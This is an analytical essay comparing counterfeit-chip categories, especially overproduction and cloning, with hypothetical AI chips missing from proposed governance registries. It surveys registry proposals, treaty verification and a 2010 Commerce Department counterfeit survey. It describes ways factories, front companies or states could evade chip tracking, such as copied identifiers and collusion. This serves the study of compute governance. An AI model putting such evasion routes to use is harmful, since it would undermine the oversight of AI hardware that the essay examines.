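# Overproduced and cloned chips compared with unregistered AI chips

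## The seven types of counterfeit chip, and what an unregistered AI chip is

A counterfeit chip is an integrated circuit whose origin, condition or quality differs from what its seller claims. Engineers have studied counterfeits mainly because of the harm they could cause in aircraft, weapons or medical devices. In recent years, people who work on AI policy have begun to worry about the same supply chain for a different reason. The most capable AI systems run on very large numbers of specialised chips, and several proposals for governing AI depend on a government or treaty body knowing how many of those chips exist and who has them. A chip missing from that count may be correctly labelled and work perfectly well, but someone made it and kept it out of the records. Engineers who study counterfeits have already described how a chip factory could do that.

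### How an AI chip is made

The work begins at a design house, a company that designs a chip and owns the design but usually pays others to make it. Nvidia is the largest in AI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI policy, estimated before the 2024 US election that Nvidia and its rival AMD together held more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips. Engineers first describe the circuit's logic, then turn that description into a layout, a file that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. They seldom do all of this in-house. Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor (2013) point out in *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques* that design houses reuse ready-made blocks and spread the work over several places, and even several countries, so many people may handle parts of a design before any chip is made.

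The layout then goes onto masks, the patterned plates through which light prints the circuit onto silicon, layer by layer. The design house pays for the masks, but they are used by the foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For the leading AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan, which uses printing machines from the Dutch company ASML. The foundry prints the same pattern many times on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is later cut into dies, each carrying one copy of the circuit. Because the foundry has the masks, it can print another wafer without asking the design house for anything.

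Tiny flaws ruin some dies, and the large dies in AI chips are more likely to have flaws than small ones, so the foundry tests the dies while they are still on the wafer. The share that work well enough to use is the yield, and the design house may have to rely on the foundry to report it accurately. The design house can sometimes switch off the damaged part of a failed die and sell the rest as a lesser model.

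Good dies go to a packager, which assembles them with memory and connections into finished chips and often tests them. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC does much of the packaging for AI chips itself, and specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor do some of the rest. Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Supermicro then fit the chips onto boards, add cooling and networking, and ship complete machines to data centres.

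In 2013, Guin et al. used a simpler model of the supply chain, for chips in general. Its stages are design, fabrication, assembly (their word for packaging), distribution, use in a system and disposal. It has no separate step for stacked memory.

### What counts as counterfeit

The definition that most of this literature starts from comes out of a US Navy problem. In 2007 the Naval Air Systems Command suspected that fake and defective parts were getting into its weapon systems, and it asked the Commerce Department to find out how bad things were. The answer was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010). (The same bureau now administers the export controls on AI chips.) For its survey the bureau treated an electronic part as counterfeit if any one of five things was true of it:

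1. it is a copy that nobody authorised;
2. it departs from the original maker's design, model or performance standards;
3. the original maker did not produce it, or contractors without authority did;
4. it is the original maker's own product, but defective, below specification or used, and the seller offers it as new or working;
5. its markings or its paperwork are false.

The bureau deliberately made this definition broad to include the views of different parts of the supply chain, and noted in a footnote that industry typically uses narrower ones.

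The glossary kept by ERAI, a private organisation that collects reports of counterfeit parts, defines the original component manufacturer as the company that designs a part and holds, or is seeking, the rights to it. That company may contract out the manufacturing. By this definition, Nvidia is the original maker of its AI chips even though it owns no foundry, and TSMC is its contractor.

Overproduction fits the bureau's definition a little awkwardly. Suppose a foundry has a contract for 10,000 dies and makes 11,000. It is not an unauthorised contractor in the ordinary sense, since it was entitled to make the first 10,000 on the same machines with the same masks. The extra 1,000 meet the definition only if "without authority" describes the production run rather than the company. That seems the sensible reading, and Guin and his co-authors in effect adopted it, but the bureau did not state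 it explicitly.

Whether overproduced chips are counterfeit depends on the definition, and other official definitions are narrower. ERAI's *How to spot a counterfeit* lists several, some of which are based on deception. Under US defence procurement rules, someone must have knowingly passed the part off as the original manufacturer's. The industry standard AS5553C also covers reckless and negligent misrepresentation. EU customs law requires the misuse of a trade mark. The US criminal code exempts a mark if the producer had permission, at the time of production, to use it on that type of goods. A packager that had a contract to put Nvidia's name on a certain model, and then made too many, could therefore at least argue that the extra chips carry genuine marks, though the design house could presumably still sue for breach of contract.

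### The seven types

Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor adopted the Commerce Department's five-part definition, examined the supply chain for weak points, and sorted counterfeits into seven types. The examples below are simple illustrations.

| Type | What it is | Example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used chip that someone takes from old equipment and sells as new | A trader heats a discarded circuit board, pulls off the processor, cleans it and sells it as unused | Use and disposal |
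| Remarked | A chip whose label someone has changed to show another grade, maker, date or model | A dealer sands the label off a commercial-grade part and prints a military-grade one | Packaging, use and disposal |
| Overproduced | A chip of the genuine design that a foundry or packager makes and sells outside its contract | A foundry reports 35 working dies on a wafer that had 40, and sells the other five | Fabrication and packaging |
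| Out-of-specification | A chip that failed the maker's tests and that someone sells anyway | A thief takes rejects from a scrap bin and puts them on the open market | Fabrication and packaging; also use and disposal |
| Cloned | A copy that an unauthorised manufacturer makes from a stolen or reverse-engineered design | An employee carries the layout files to another company, which has its own chips made from them | Design and fabrication |
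| Forged documentation | A chip that comes with false papers | A seller attaches a genuine test certificate from one batch to a different batch | Distribution |
| Tampered | A chip that someone has altered to do something harmful or secret | A hidden circuit shuts the chip down when a certain signal arrives | Any stage |

The last column shows where each type can start. All seven can reach buyers through distributors. Guin and his co-authors thought the main danger came from unauthorised distributors, which are brokers with no agreement with the original maker.

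The types overlap. A recycled chip often needs a new label before anyone can sell it as new, which makes it remarked as well, and a dealer with overproduced chips may want forged papers for them. Recycled and remarked parts make up most of the reported cases, and most of the testing industry developed in response to them. Neither type adds to the world's stock of chips, because somebody has only changed the label or apparent history of a chip that already existed.

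Overproduction does add chips. The design house knows how many wafers it ordered, but some dies are legitimately discarded after testing at the foundry and again at the packager. A dishonest foundry can report more failures than it had and keep the difference, and a dishonest packager can do the same with the dies it receives. The extra chips come from the genuine masks, but they may not be as good as the authorised ones, because they often skip some of the testing that the design house would have required. The whole company need not be involved. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, a later survey by Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014), describes the culprits as unauthorised actors inside a foundry, assembly plant or test site, which could include a few employees working on their own account.

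Cloning also adds chips, but the cloner has no contract and must get the design by stealing it or by reverse-engineering a genuine chip. The cloner saves the cost of development but still has to find a factory able to make the chip. The two types overlap more than the table suggests, because Guin et al. list cloning among the things a foundry itself might do. A foundry already has the design files, so it is overproducing if it runs more wafers than the customer ordered, and cloning if it uses the design to produce its own version or passes the files to someone who will.

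Shorter lists of counterfeit types leave out tampering. Guin, Huang and colleagues name six types in their abstract and add tampering as a seventh in the body of the paper. Tampering differs somewhat from the other types, since a tampered chip may come from the right factory, in the right quantity, with accurate paperwork. It still counts as counterfeit because it behaves outside its specification, a reason included in ERAI's *Glossary Index*.

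The same seven types appear in AS6171, a standard from the engineering body SAE International for laboratories that test suspect parts. Azarian (2022), who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, lists all seven in his briefing *SAE AS6171*, but says that the release then current did not cover tampered parts and that later releases would. SAE International's companion document, *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), gives a method for working out how well a set of tests catches counterfeits, and also omits tampering. A reader who sees "the six types" can safely assume that tampering is the missing one.

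The limits of testing bear directly on counting chips. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) covers parts whose history nobody can vouch for. According to its scope statement, tests can reveal signs of counterfeiting but cannot confirm that a part is authentic. Confirming that requires a known and unbroken chain of custody back to the authorised maker.

### Chip registries, and the chips missing from them

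A chip registry would be a chain of custody for a whole class of product, recording every AI chip made, its identifier, its owner and sometimes its location. An employee of the AI company Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, sketched an early version in a 2023 essay in Asterisk. According to the essay, advanced AI chips already left the factory with unique numbers that were fairly hard to remove, and fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make such chips. A registry could list each number with its owner's name, update the entry whenever the chip changed hands, and keep track of damaged and retired chips. Governments and industry already keep similar records for nuclear material, company shares and cars. The essay suggested a government agency as the most plausible keeper, though an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog might also do it.

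Guin et al. explain that the usual way to give a chip a permanent electronic number is to write it in after fabrication, for instance by blowing tiny fuses on the die. A newly made die has no such number, so a registry that relies on these numbers can't track a chip until someone gives it one.

People have proposed registries for two main purposes. One is export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Convergence Analysis designed a registration policy for the United States with this problem in mind. Makers would register each high-end chip, and owners would report each transfer. The group expected registration to be easy to enforce, since only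 two or three American companies would have to comply. It expected transfer reporting to be hard to enforce, because the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves, and trying to do so would probably anger its allies. The group also saw the registry as groundwork for later rules, such as limits on how much computing power an organisation may hold.

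The other purpose is to support international agreements, since states that promise one another to limit what they do with AI will each want to know what hardware the others have. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip at manufacture, in a central record of owners, transfers, locations and declared purposes. A new international body would keep the record, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more modest start, in which producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a registry. This arrangement could grow into an agreement that denies the most advanced chips to countries that don't join.

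The strictest version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. States would gather their AI chips into declared facilities and give the treaty's monitoring body a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and any serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would still count as a working one until the monitoring body had arranged to certify its destruction. Otherwise, a state could report working chips as broken and keep using them.

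In all these schemes, the keeper of the registry first learns of a chip through a declaration by its maker, seller or owner. To compensate for this weakness, the schemes add audits of data centres and, in some versions, monitoring of chip factories.

A registry of chips is different from a record of what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses the second kind, in which data centre operators log the jobs they run. An operator could cheat on these logs by misdescribing the work, for example by splitting one big training job so that it looks like several small ones, even if all its chips are registered.

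No comprehensive public registry of AI chips exists, either in the United States or internationally, although manufacturers keep their own records of serial numbers and sales. The closest proposal under discussion is the Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of exported chips. It was one of three chip-security bills that members of Congress were considering for the annual defence bill in November 2026. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. On-site audits would meet the requirement, as would a signal from the chip that shows its approximate location.

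The Semiconductor Industry Association has resisted even this, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him in private that they could of course track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. If the bill passes, it will help officials find exported chips that have been diverted, but it will not give them a list of all existing chips.

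An unregistered AI chip is a working AI chip that the registry should list but does not. Such chips are hypothetical for now. A chip could be missing from the registry either because the factory or packager never reported making it, or because someone removed it from the registry while it still worked, for example by reporting it destroyed.

The word "should" excludes many chips that would be missing from a registry or listed incorrectly. A smuggled chip whose number is still on the list is registered. Its listed owner or address is wrong, but the total number of chips is still correct. A chip too weak to meet the registry's threshold doesn't need to be listed. Chips made before the registry opened, or in a country that never joined, are harder to classify. An undeclared chip from 2024 is unregistered if the rules require owners to declare old stock. Otherwise it is outside the system, however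 much computing it can do.

A chip can be unregistered regardless of what it looks like or whether it works as advertised. Its buyer may know what it is and be satisfied with it, and the party deceived is whoever keeps count of the chips. In most of the seven types of counterfeit, someone deceives a customer. In overproduction and cloning, the owner of the design is also a victim, and perhaps the main one.

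## Comparing each type with an AI chip missing from the registry

Overproduction and cloning both add chips to the world's stock, which makes them the obvious candidates for comparison with an unregistered AI chip. But a counterfeit can resemble an unregistered chip in other ways too, and five questions help to compare them:

1. Does it add a new chip, or move an existing one? A chip that has only moved leaves the registry's total correct.
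2. Is it physically the same as a lawful chip? If so, nobody can pick it out just by examining it.
3. At which stage does it escape the record? Inspectors who arrive later than that have to work backwards.
4. Who is deceived: the buyer, the design house or the regulator? People who find they have been cheated tend to complain, and investigators rely on complaints.
5. Which record would expose it? The registry itself may be enough, or it may take a factory's internal accounts.

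The table shows the answers to these questions, assuming a registry exists. Its last row, an AI chip that a factory made but never reported, is the baseline for comparing the others.

| Type | New or existing chip? | Same as a lawful chip? | Where it escapes the record | Who is deceived | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled | Existing, though the registry may list it as scrapped | Yes, but worn | Disposal | Buyer | Missing proof of destruction |
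| Remarked | Existing | Yes, under a false label | Distribution | Buyer | The chip's electronic number, checked against its label |
| Overproduced | New | Yes, though perhaps less tested | Fabrication or packaging | Design house, sometimes the buyer | Factory counts of wafers, dies and memory |
| Out-of-specification | An existing die that the maker wrote off | Same design, with a fault | Testing | Buyer, often the maker | Scrap records, checked against the scrap |
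| Cloned | New | Seldom exactly | Fabrication, at a factory outside the system | Buyer | Records of chipmaking machines and memory sales |
| Forged documentation | Existing | Usually | Distribution | Buyer | The issuer's own copy of the papers |
| Tampered | Existing | No, though it may look the same | Usually nowhere, since it stays on the list | Buyer or user | A sample chip, checked against the approved design |
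| Unregistered AI chip | New | Yes | Fabrication or packaging | Regulator, sometimes the design house | Factory counts of wafers, dies and memory |

Overproduction differs from the last row mainly in who is deceived. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) partly explains the similarity by dividing the seven types into two groups. It classes recycled, remarked, out-of-specification and forged-document parts as after-market problems, and overproduction, cloning and tampering as design and fabrication problems. A registry is most vulnerable during fabrication, because a chip can exist then without anyone outside the factory knowing about it.

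*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly distinguishes tracking new chips from finding existing ones in its analysis of proposed AI treaties. If inspectors track all new production, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If a factory leaked chips, inspectors would have to keep searching.

### The case for overproduction

A foundry that overproduced an AI chip would use the design house's masks, so the extra chips would run the same software and fit the same servers as the authorised ones. An inspector would probably find nothing wrong with an extra chip except that its number was not in the registry.

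Engineers have proposed using a database to catch overproduced chips of other kinds. Guin and colleagues describe a secure database that holds the identifier of every genuine chip, so that anyone with a suspect chip can look it up. They conclude that a chip with no match is very likely overproduced. An inspector who checked a data centre's chips against a registry would be running the same test.

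The AI proposals also include factory checks for missing chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start monitoring at fabrication and halt AI chip production at any plant where monitors could not track it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest random visits to chip factories to check that no production line is making unregistered AI chips. They would also register the chipmaking machines and check that each one is still on the production line its owner declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds inventory audits, cameras and employee interviews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors compare what a plant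 received with what it shipped and what it still holds. All of these measures would also catch an ordinary overproducer.

A copied identifier could, however, defeat the database test. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a dishonest test site that reads a chip's identifier during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. An overproducer could similarly give an extra chip the number of a lawful one. The lookup would then find a match, and inspectors would discover the fraud only if they found the same number in two places. It may be more realistic to expect an unregistered AI chip to have a copied number than no number, because a chip with a copied number could be installed in an inspected data centre, while one without a number would have to stay hidden.

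AI chips also differ from the chips covered in most of the counterfeit literature because a bare AI die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A foundry that hid 1,000 good dies would need memory for all of them and a packager willing to assemble them without recording the work. That makes overproduction harder, although TSMC has its own packaging lines and would need fewer outside accomplices than a foundry that only makes wafers.

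Skipped tests probably matter less for overproduced AI chips than for chips in aircraft, missiles or medical devices, where a failure can be dangerous. A data centre operator running thousands of AI chips expects some to fail and can replace them, so might accept chips that haven't been fully tested.

### Whether anyone could clone an advanced AI chip

If cloning were easy, it would be a worse problem for a registry than overproduction. Auditors can compare a foundry's wafers with its reported output only if they know about the foundry. A clone could come from a factory that no inspector visits, and the design house's records, though accurate, would not reveal it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls such untraced products "ghost chips" and argues that it would be difficult to build a factory that could make them anywhere near the state of the art.

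The cloner first needs the design. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) lists those who might try to extract one as an end customer, the foundry, the engineers who do the logic or the layout, and the suppliers of ready-made blocks. The foundry already has the layout and, as Perez and Pagliarini point out, can study it with hardly any effort, whereas a customer has only a finished chip.

An engineer working from a finished chip removes the package with acid or a milling tool, then strips the die one layer at a time and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. Software joins the photographs into a complete picture of each layer and stacks the pictures. It picks out the wires and transistors and produces a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them.

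*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 187 papers on this kind of work and found that academic researchers are far behind the factories. Most papers that named a chip generation covered ones introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered FinFETs, the finned transistors that the industry adopted from about 2012 and that today's leading AI chips use, and none covered the generation after that. The equipment costs millions of dollars, people still have to correct the software's mistakes by hand, and a perfect result takes several samples of the same chip because an error in stripping a layer cannot be undone.

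This is weaker evidence about governments than about universities. Karadağ and colleagues note that in practice these methods are used mostly in national security and supply-chain work, where people have good reasons not to publish. A state could also steal the design files and not need a microscope. I would not base the case against cloning on the difficulty of getting the design.

The next step is harder to avoid because a layout is drawn to suit one foundry's manufacturing process. *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* (2025) explains that each foundry supplies design rules for each of its processes, such as the minimum width of wires and the spacing between them. A layout that breaks the rules may still print, but some of the resulting chips will not work. Perez and Pagliarini count incompatible rules among the main obstacles to split manufacturing, a security technique in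 which one foundry makes a chip's transistors and another adds the upper wiring. The two foundries' rules must agree where the layers meet, and such pairs of foundries are hard to find.

*ReLay* (2026) tested ways of moving analog circuit layouts between two older processes, SKY130 and GF180. The crudest method, enlarging the whole layout until it satisfied the new process's rules, made it two to three times as long on each side, or four to nine times the area. *ReLay* also introduces software designed to avoid this growth and keep each device at its original size. Moving a circuit still changes its performance, because supply voltages and transistors differ between processes. These were small circuits on old technology, so the results are weak evidence of how hard it would be to move an AI chip, and tools of this kind are likely to improve.

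Engineers usually move large digital chips between foundries differently, by going back to the description of the logic and producing a new layout for the new process. Apple did this in 2015 with its A9 phone processor, which both Samsung and TSMC made. Tesla plans to do it with its AI5 chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made*, Elon Musk said that the two foundries would make slightly different versions because they "translate designs to physical form differently". Apple and Tesla own their designs and had the foundries' help. A thief with only the layout would be in a much weaker position and would want the logic description as well.

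The size of an AI chip also makes it harder to copy. The research group Epoch AI puts the largest logic die that a factory can make at about 850 mm². It also estimates that the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading foundry. A circuit that filled an 850 mm² die at TSMC would therefore need nearly 1,700 mm² at SMIC. The copyist would have to split it across at least two dies and design the connections between them, which goes well beyond copying. An older Nvidia design, from when TSMC's processes were closer to SMIC's current ones, would be a more realistic target.

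Only TSMC could make chips from a stolen TSMC layout without changing it, and TSMC already has the file. If it made them without permission, that would be overproduction.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that governments could prevent covert chip production for years by tracking critical equipment, such as the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten also judge that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, but say this could change if weaker chips became good enough for dangerous work, since a factory for weaker chips can be smaller and simpler.

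A publicly known factory could also go unmonitored if it is in a country that has not joined the agreement, or that has joined but refuses inspections. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated chip plants whose ownership is unclear. Outsiders know that the plants exist, but that doesn't tell them how many dies the plants produce.

The owner of such a factory might clone Nvidia's chips mainly to use Nvidia's software. Epoch AI considers that software far more mature than Huawei's, which helps customers get more work out of each chip, and a faithful copy might be able to use it. But a copyist who has to redo the layout and split up the dies is already doing much of the work of designing a chip, and may prefer to design one that suits the factory.

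Huawei has done this. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank them to about 400 mm², probably to improve the yield. It also seems to have designed one version of the 950 around a lower-bandwidth memory that Chinese suppliers could deliver in quantity. TrendForce lists Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba and Baidu among the other companies competing for SMIC's limited capacity to make their own designs.

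If Huawei made 10,000 Ascend chips and left them out of a registry that should list them, they would be unregistered AI chips. They would also be genuine, because Huawei owns the design and is the original maker, and its customers would get what they paid for. None of the seven types of counterfeit covers this case, which seems to me more likely than a cloned Nvidia chip. For now, Huawei's output is limited, mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A cloner in China would face the same shortage.

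### What the other five types resemble

The remaining types correspond to other ways of evading a registry or an export control, and most of them do not change the number of chips.

Remarking resembles a disguised shipment, in which a smuggler labels a restricted chip as something that anyone may export. But a counterfeiter usually relabels a chip to make it look more valuable, while a smuggler wants it to attract less attention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that customs officers inspect shipments and check them against the registry, which should work well if they read the chip's electronic number instead of relying on the label.

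Forged papers resemble diversion, where a chip goes to someone other than the declared buyer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, so that each company in the chain has a reason to check the next one. It also proposes random audits, arguing that a frontier training run needs so many chips that auditors would not have to check every one. This argument is weaker if the evader already has most of the chips it needs and is only acquiring the rest.

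Recycling a chip is similar to salvaging an AI chip and keeping it off the registry. Someone could take AI chips from retired servers, report them destroyed and reuse them, or collect old chips that were never registered. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer training methods can combine different kinds of hardware. An evader could therefore add older, unregistered chips to a declared system and push a training run over a legal limit without the regulator noticing.

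There may be many such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that put the world's total at about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, the researchers attribute about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and their owners might declare them if the law required it. Even so, old chips could easily leave a bigger gap in the registry than overproduction during its first years.

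Rejected dies resemble unrecorded scrap, and they are closer to overproduced chips than the usual classification suggests. A die that a foundry has written off as a failure could end up in a working AI chip. It is out-of-specification if it failed its test and an employee stole it, but overproduced if it passed and the foundry lied, and the scrap log looks the same either way. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would deal with both cases if someone checked that the right number of dies arrived. I would rank rejected dies above clones as a match for an unregistered AI chip because they require no new factory or design.

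Tampering resembles disabling a security feature, such as one that reports a chip's location. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) treats this as a separate violation. Under its hypothetical treaty, inspectors look for large numbers of AI chips at undeclared locations and for large numbers that lack the required design features. A tampered chip may be at its declared address and carry the correct number, so the registry's count would be accurate even though its description of the chip is wrong.

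Sampling works fairly well against tampering. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors examine some chips midway through production to check that they have the required mechanisms. Aarne and Petrie give the example of inspectors testing one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 compromised devices pass through, the chance that inspectors test at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 63 per cent. Sampling offers no protection against unregistered chips, because a factory that hides a chip will keep it out of the chips that inspectors sample.

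### Four kinds of untracked production

People who worry about untracked AI chip production may have any of four situations in mind. If a registry lists 10,000 chips of a certain design but 11,000 exist, it matters a good deal who arranged for the other 1,000.

The foundry may have cheated the design house, which is overproduction in the standard sense. This case is the easiest of the four for a regulator because the design house has lost money and wants to find out what happened. It can compare its orders with the foundry's reports, and it has good reason to share what it finds.

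If the foundry and the design house collude, the order, the yield report and the invoice can all agree with one another and still be false. Nobody has broken a contract, so the chips are not overproduced by Guin and colleagues' definition. Locks that only the design house can open would not help, because the design house would open them. A company that both designs and makes its chips could do all of this alone.

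Collusion may be more plausible when a state is behind it than as a commercial fraud, and treaty proposals are concerned with states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the rules. Aarne and Petrie note that governments may be able to get companies under their jurisdiction to falsify records. A government that wanted 1,000 unlisted chips could presumably ask its own design house and foundry for them, and neither would have much reason to object.

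A front company may have ordered the dies. The foundry makes what the customer ordered and records it correctly, but the customer is acting for someone else. Huawei is the best-known beneficiary of diverted production. The Decoder reports an estimate that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies despite export controls. The hidden buyer may own the design, so the dies need not be counterfeit. Counting wafers would not reveal the problem, because none are missing. Someone has to find out who the customer is, and Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to do much of this work.

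Finally, another factory may have cloned the chip by copying its design, with all the difficulties described above. The original foundry's records would show no discrepancy, and an auditor who found an extra chip in a data centre might at first suspect the wrong company.

Engineers use "overproduction" only for cheating by the foundry. Research on overproduction can still help with collusion between the foundry and the design house, since the extra dies leave the same physical traces in the factory. But that research generally assumes an honest design house, so its techniques may not work if the design house is lying.

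### Buyers who want an unregistered chip

The main objection to the whole comparison is that sellers of counterfeits deceive their buyers, while the buyer of an unregistered AI chip may want it because it is unregistered. Someone who paid for a new processor and received a used one would return it if they knew, but someone planning a forbidden training run might pay extra for a chip that inspectors don't know about.

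I think this objection is correct, and it means that much of the counterfeit literature doesn't help here. Much of the defence against counterfeits depends on suspicious buyers, who pay laboratories to test parts and then report the bad ones, but a willing buyer will do neither. The seller's task is also easier because the chip needs no convincing label or forged certificate. The price may also mislead an investigator, who would normally be wary of an unusually cheap part.

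The objection is weaker against overproduction than against most of the other types, because the main deception happens before there is any buyer. A recycled chip sold as used is no longer counterfeit, and neither is a reject sold as a reject. But an overproduced chip remains overproduced even if its buyer knows everything about it, because the foundry has still broken its contract and the design house has still lost a sale.

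The comparison with overproduction still explains how a factory can make more chips than it reports and where someone might notice. The foundry has to use silicon, the packager has to assemble the dies, and someone has to supply the memory. If a packager receives enough high-bandwidth memory for 11,000 chips and the registry lists 10,000, the discrepancy exists even if the buyer is happy with the purchase.

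## What surveys and incident databases record

Overproduction may be the closest match to an unregistered AI chip, but it barely appears in the records of the several organisations that count counterfeit electronic parts. This may be because foundries and packagers rarely cheat, or because no one notices when they do.

### The Commerce Department survey

The fullest count comes from a study that the US Navy requested in 2007 and the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2010. The bureau surveyed five parts of the American supply chain about the years 2005 to 2008. It received answers from 387 organisations: 83 component manufacturers, 98 distributors, 32 circuit board assemblers, 121 defence contractors and 53 Defense Department organisations.

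Of the 387 organisations, 152 had come across counterfeits. The number of incidents rose from 3,868 in 2005 to an estimated 9,356 in 2008. The bureau thought that counterfeiting might have grown, but also that companies might have become better at testing, keeping records or paying attention. It could not separate these explanations. An incident could involve one part or a thousand, so the totals don't show how many parts were counterfeit. The bureau counted suspected counterfeits along with confirmed ones because some companies could not afford the tests needed to be sure.

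Component manufacturers reported 8,644 of the incidents in 2008, or 92 per cent. They often learned about counterfeits from their customers, so the totals depend heavily on what customers noticed and reported.

The questionnaire listed nine types of counterfeit. Among chips, the most common was a used chip re-marked as a new one of a higher grade. Non-working fakes and new chips re-marked as a higher grade were also common. Working copies, the category nearest to cloning, were among the least common on the bureau's chart. Among simpler parts, such as capacitors and diodes, non-working fakes were the most common type, but a notable number of counterfeits were working copies. A capacitor is much easier to copy than a chip, which would explain the difference.

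One of the nine types was an "unauthorized overrun", another name for overproduction. The bureau left it out of the charts of types, explaining in a footnote that only a few respondents had reported overruns.

### Why a good extra chip goes unreported

The bureau also asked companies how they had discovered the counterfeits. The answers for 2008 add up to 6,828 incidents, about 2,500 fewer than the year's total, so the survey doesn't record how at least a quarter of that year's incidents were discovered. The last column of the table below is this report's own assessment of whether each route would be likely to catch a good extra chip, meaning an overproduced chip that works as well as an authorised one.

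| How the company found out | Incidents in 2008 | Likely to catch a good extra chip? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer returned the part as defective | 1,261 | No, because the chip works |
| The company found a defect or poor performance | 1,116 | No, for the same reason |
| The markings, appearance or condition looked wrong | 929 | Unlikely, if the usual packager marked it |
| The original manufacturer sent a warning | 835 | Only if the manufacturer already knew |
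| Testing | 776 | Unlikely, because the design is genuine |
| A customer suspected a counterfeit | 693 | Perhaps, if the price or seller seemed odd |
| US Customs sent a warning | 604 | Unlikely, if the marks look right |
| The company investigated on its own initiative | 341 | Perhaps, if it compared production records |
| An equipment maker sent a warning | 180 | Only if the equipment maker already knew |
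| All other routes | 93 | Perhaps, for the 15 with missing paperwork |

The two most common routes account for 2,377 incidents, more than a third of those in the table. Both begin with a chip that doesn't work properly. A buyer would have no reason to return an extra chip that works, and most of the other routes depend on a visible or measurable difference that such a chip wouldn't have.

The questionnaire oddly listed overruns by contract manufacturers as a way of discovering counterfeits, though overruns are a cause of counterfeits. Manufacturers, distributors, board assemblers and contractors all reported zero incidents in this category for 2008.

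Differences in how often buyers report each kind of chip could greatly distort the record. Suppose that 1,000 fakes that don't work and 1,000 working overproduced chips are in circulation, and that buyers report half of the fakes but only one in 500 of the overproduced chips. A database would then contain 500 fakes and two overproduced chips, so overproduction would seem 250 times rarer than faking even though the two were equally common. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so the survey's figures can't be corrected for them.

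Some overproduced chips may also be in the survey under other categories, because a buyer who has only the chip can't tell that the foundry made too many. If an extra chip skipped a test and later failed, its buyer would probably report a defective part or a fake. If a broker had changed the date on it, the buyer might report an invalid marking.

The component manufacturers had the records and the motive to catch an overrun, and they reported almost none, which is fairly weak evidence that overproduction was uncommon among the companies surveyed. But many American chipmakers still ran their own factories in those years, so they had no outside foundry that could overproduce their chips. Fewer than one in five of the manufacturers surveyed audited their inventory for counterfeits, and an audit of their own warehouse would not have revealed chips that a contractor sold elsewhere.

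The bureau found that 41 per cent of chip manufacturers had tightened the rules in their contracts with outside factories for disposing of rejects, defective parts and overruns. The question combined all three, so some companies may have been worried only about rejects. Still, the finding suggests that many thought their contractors' surplus could reach the market.

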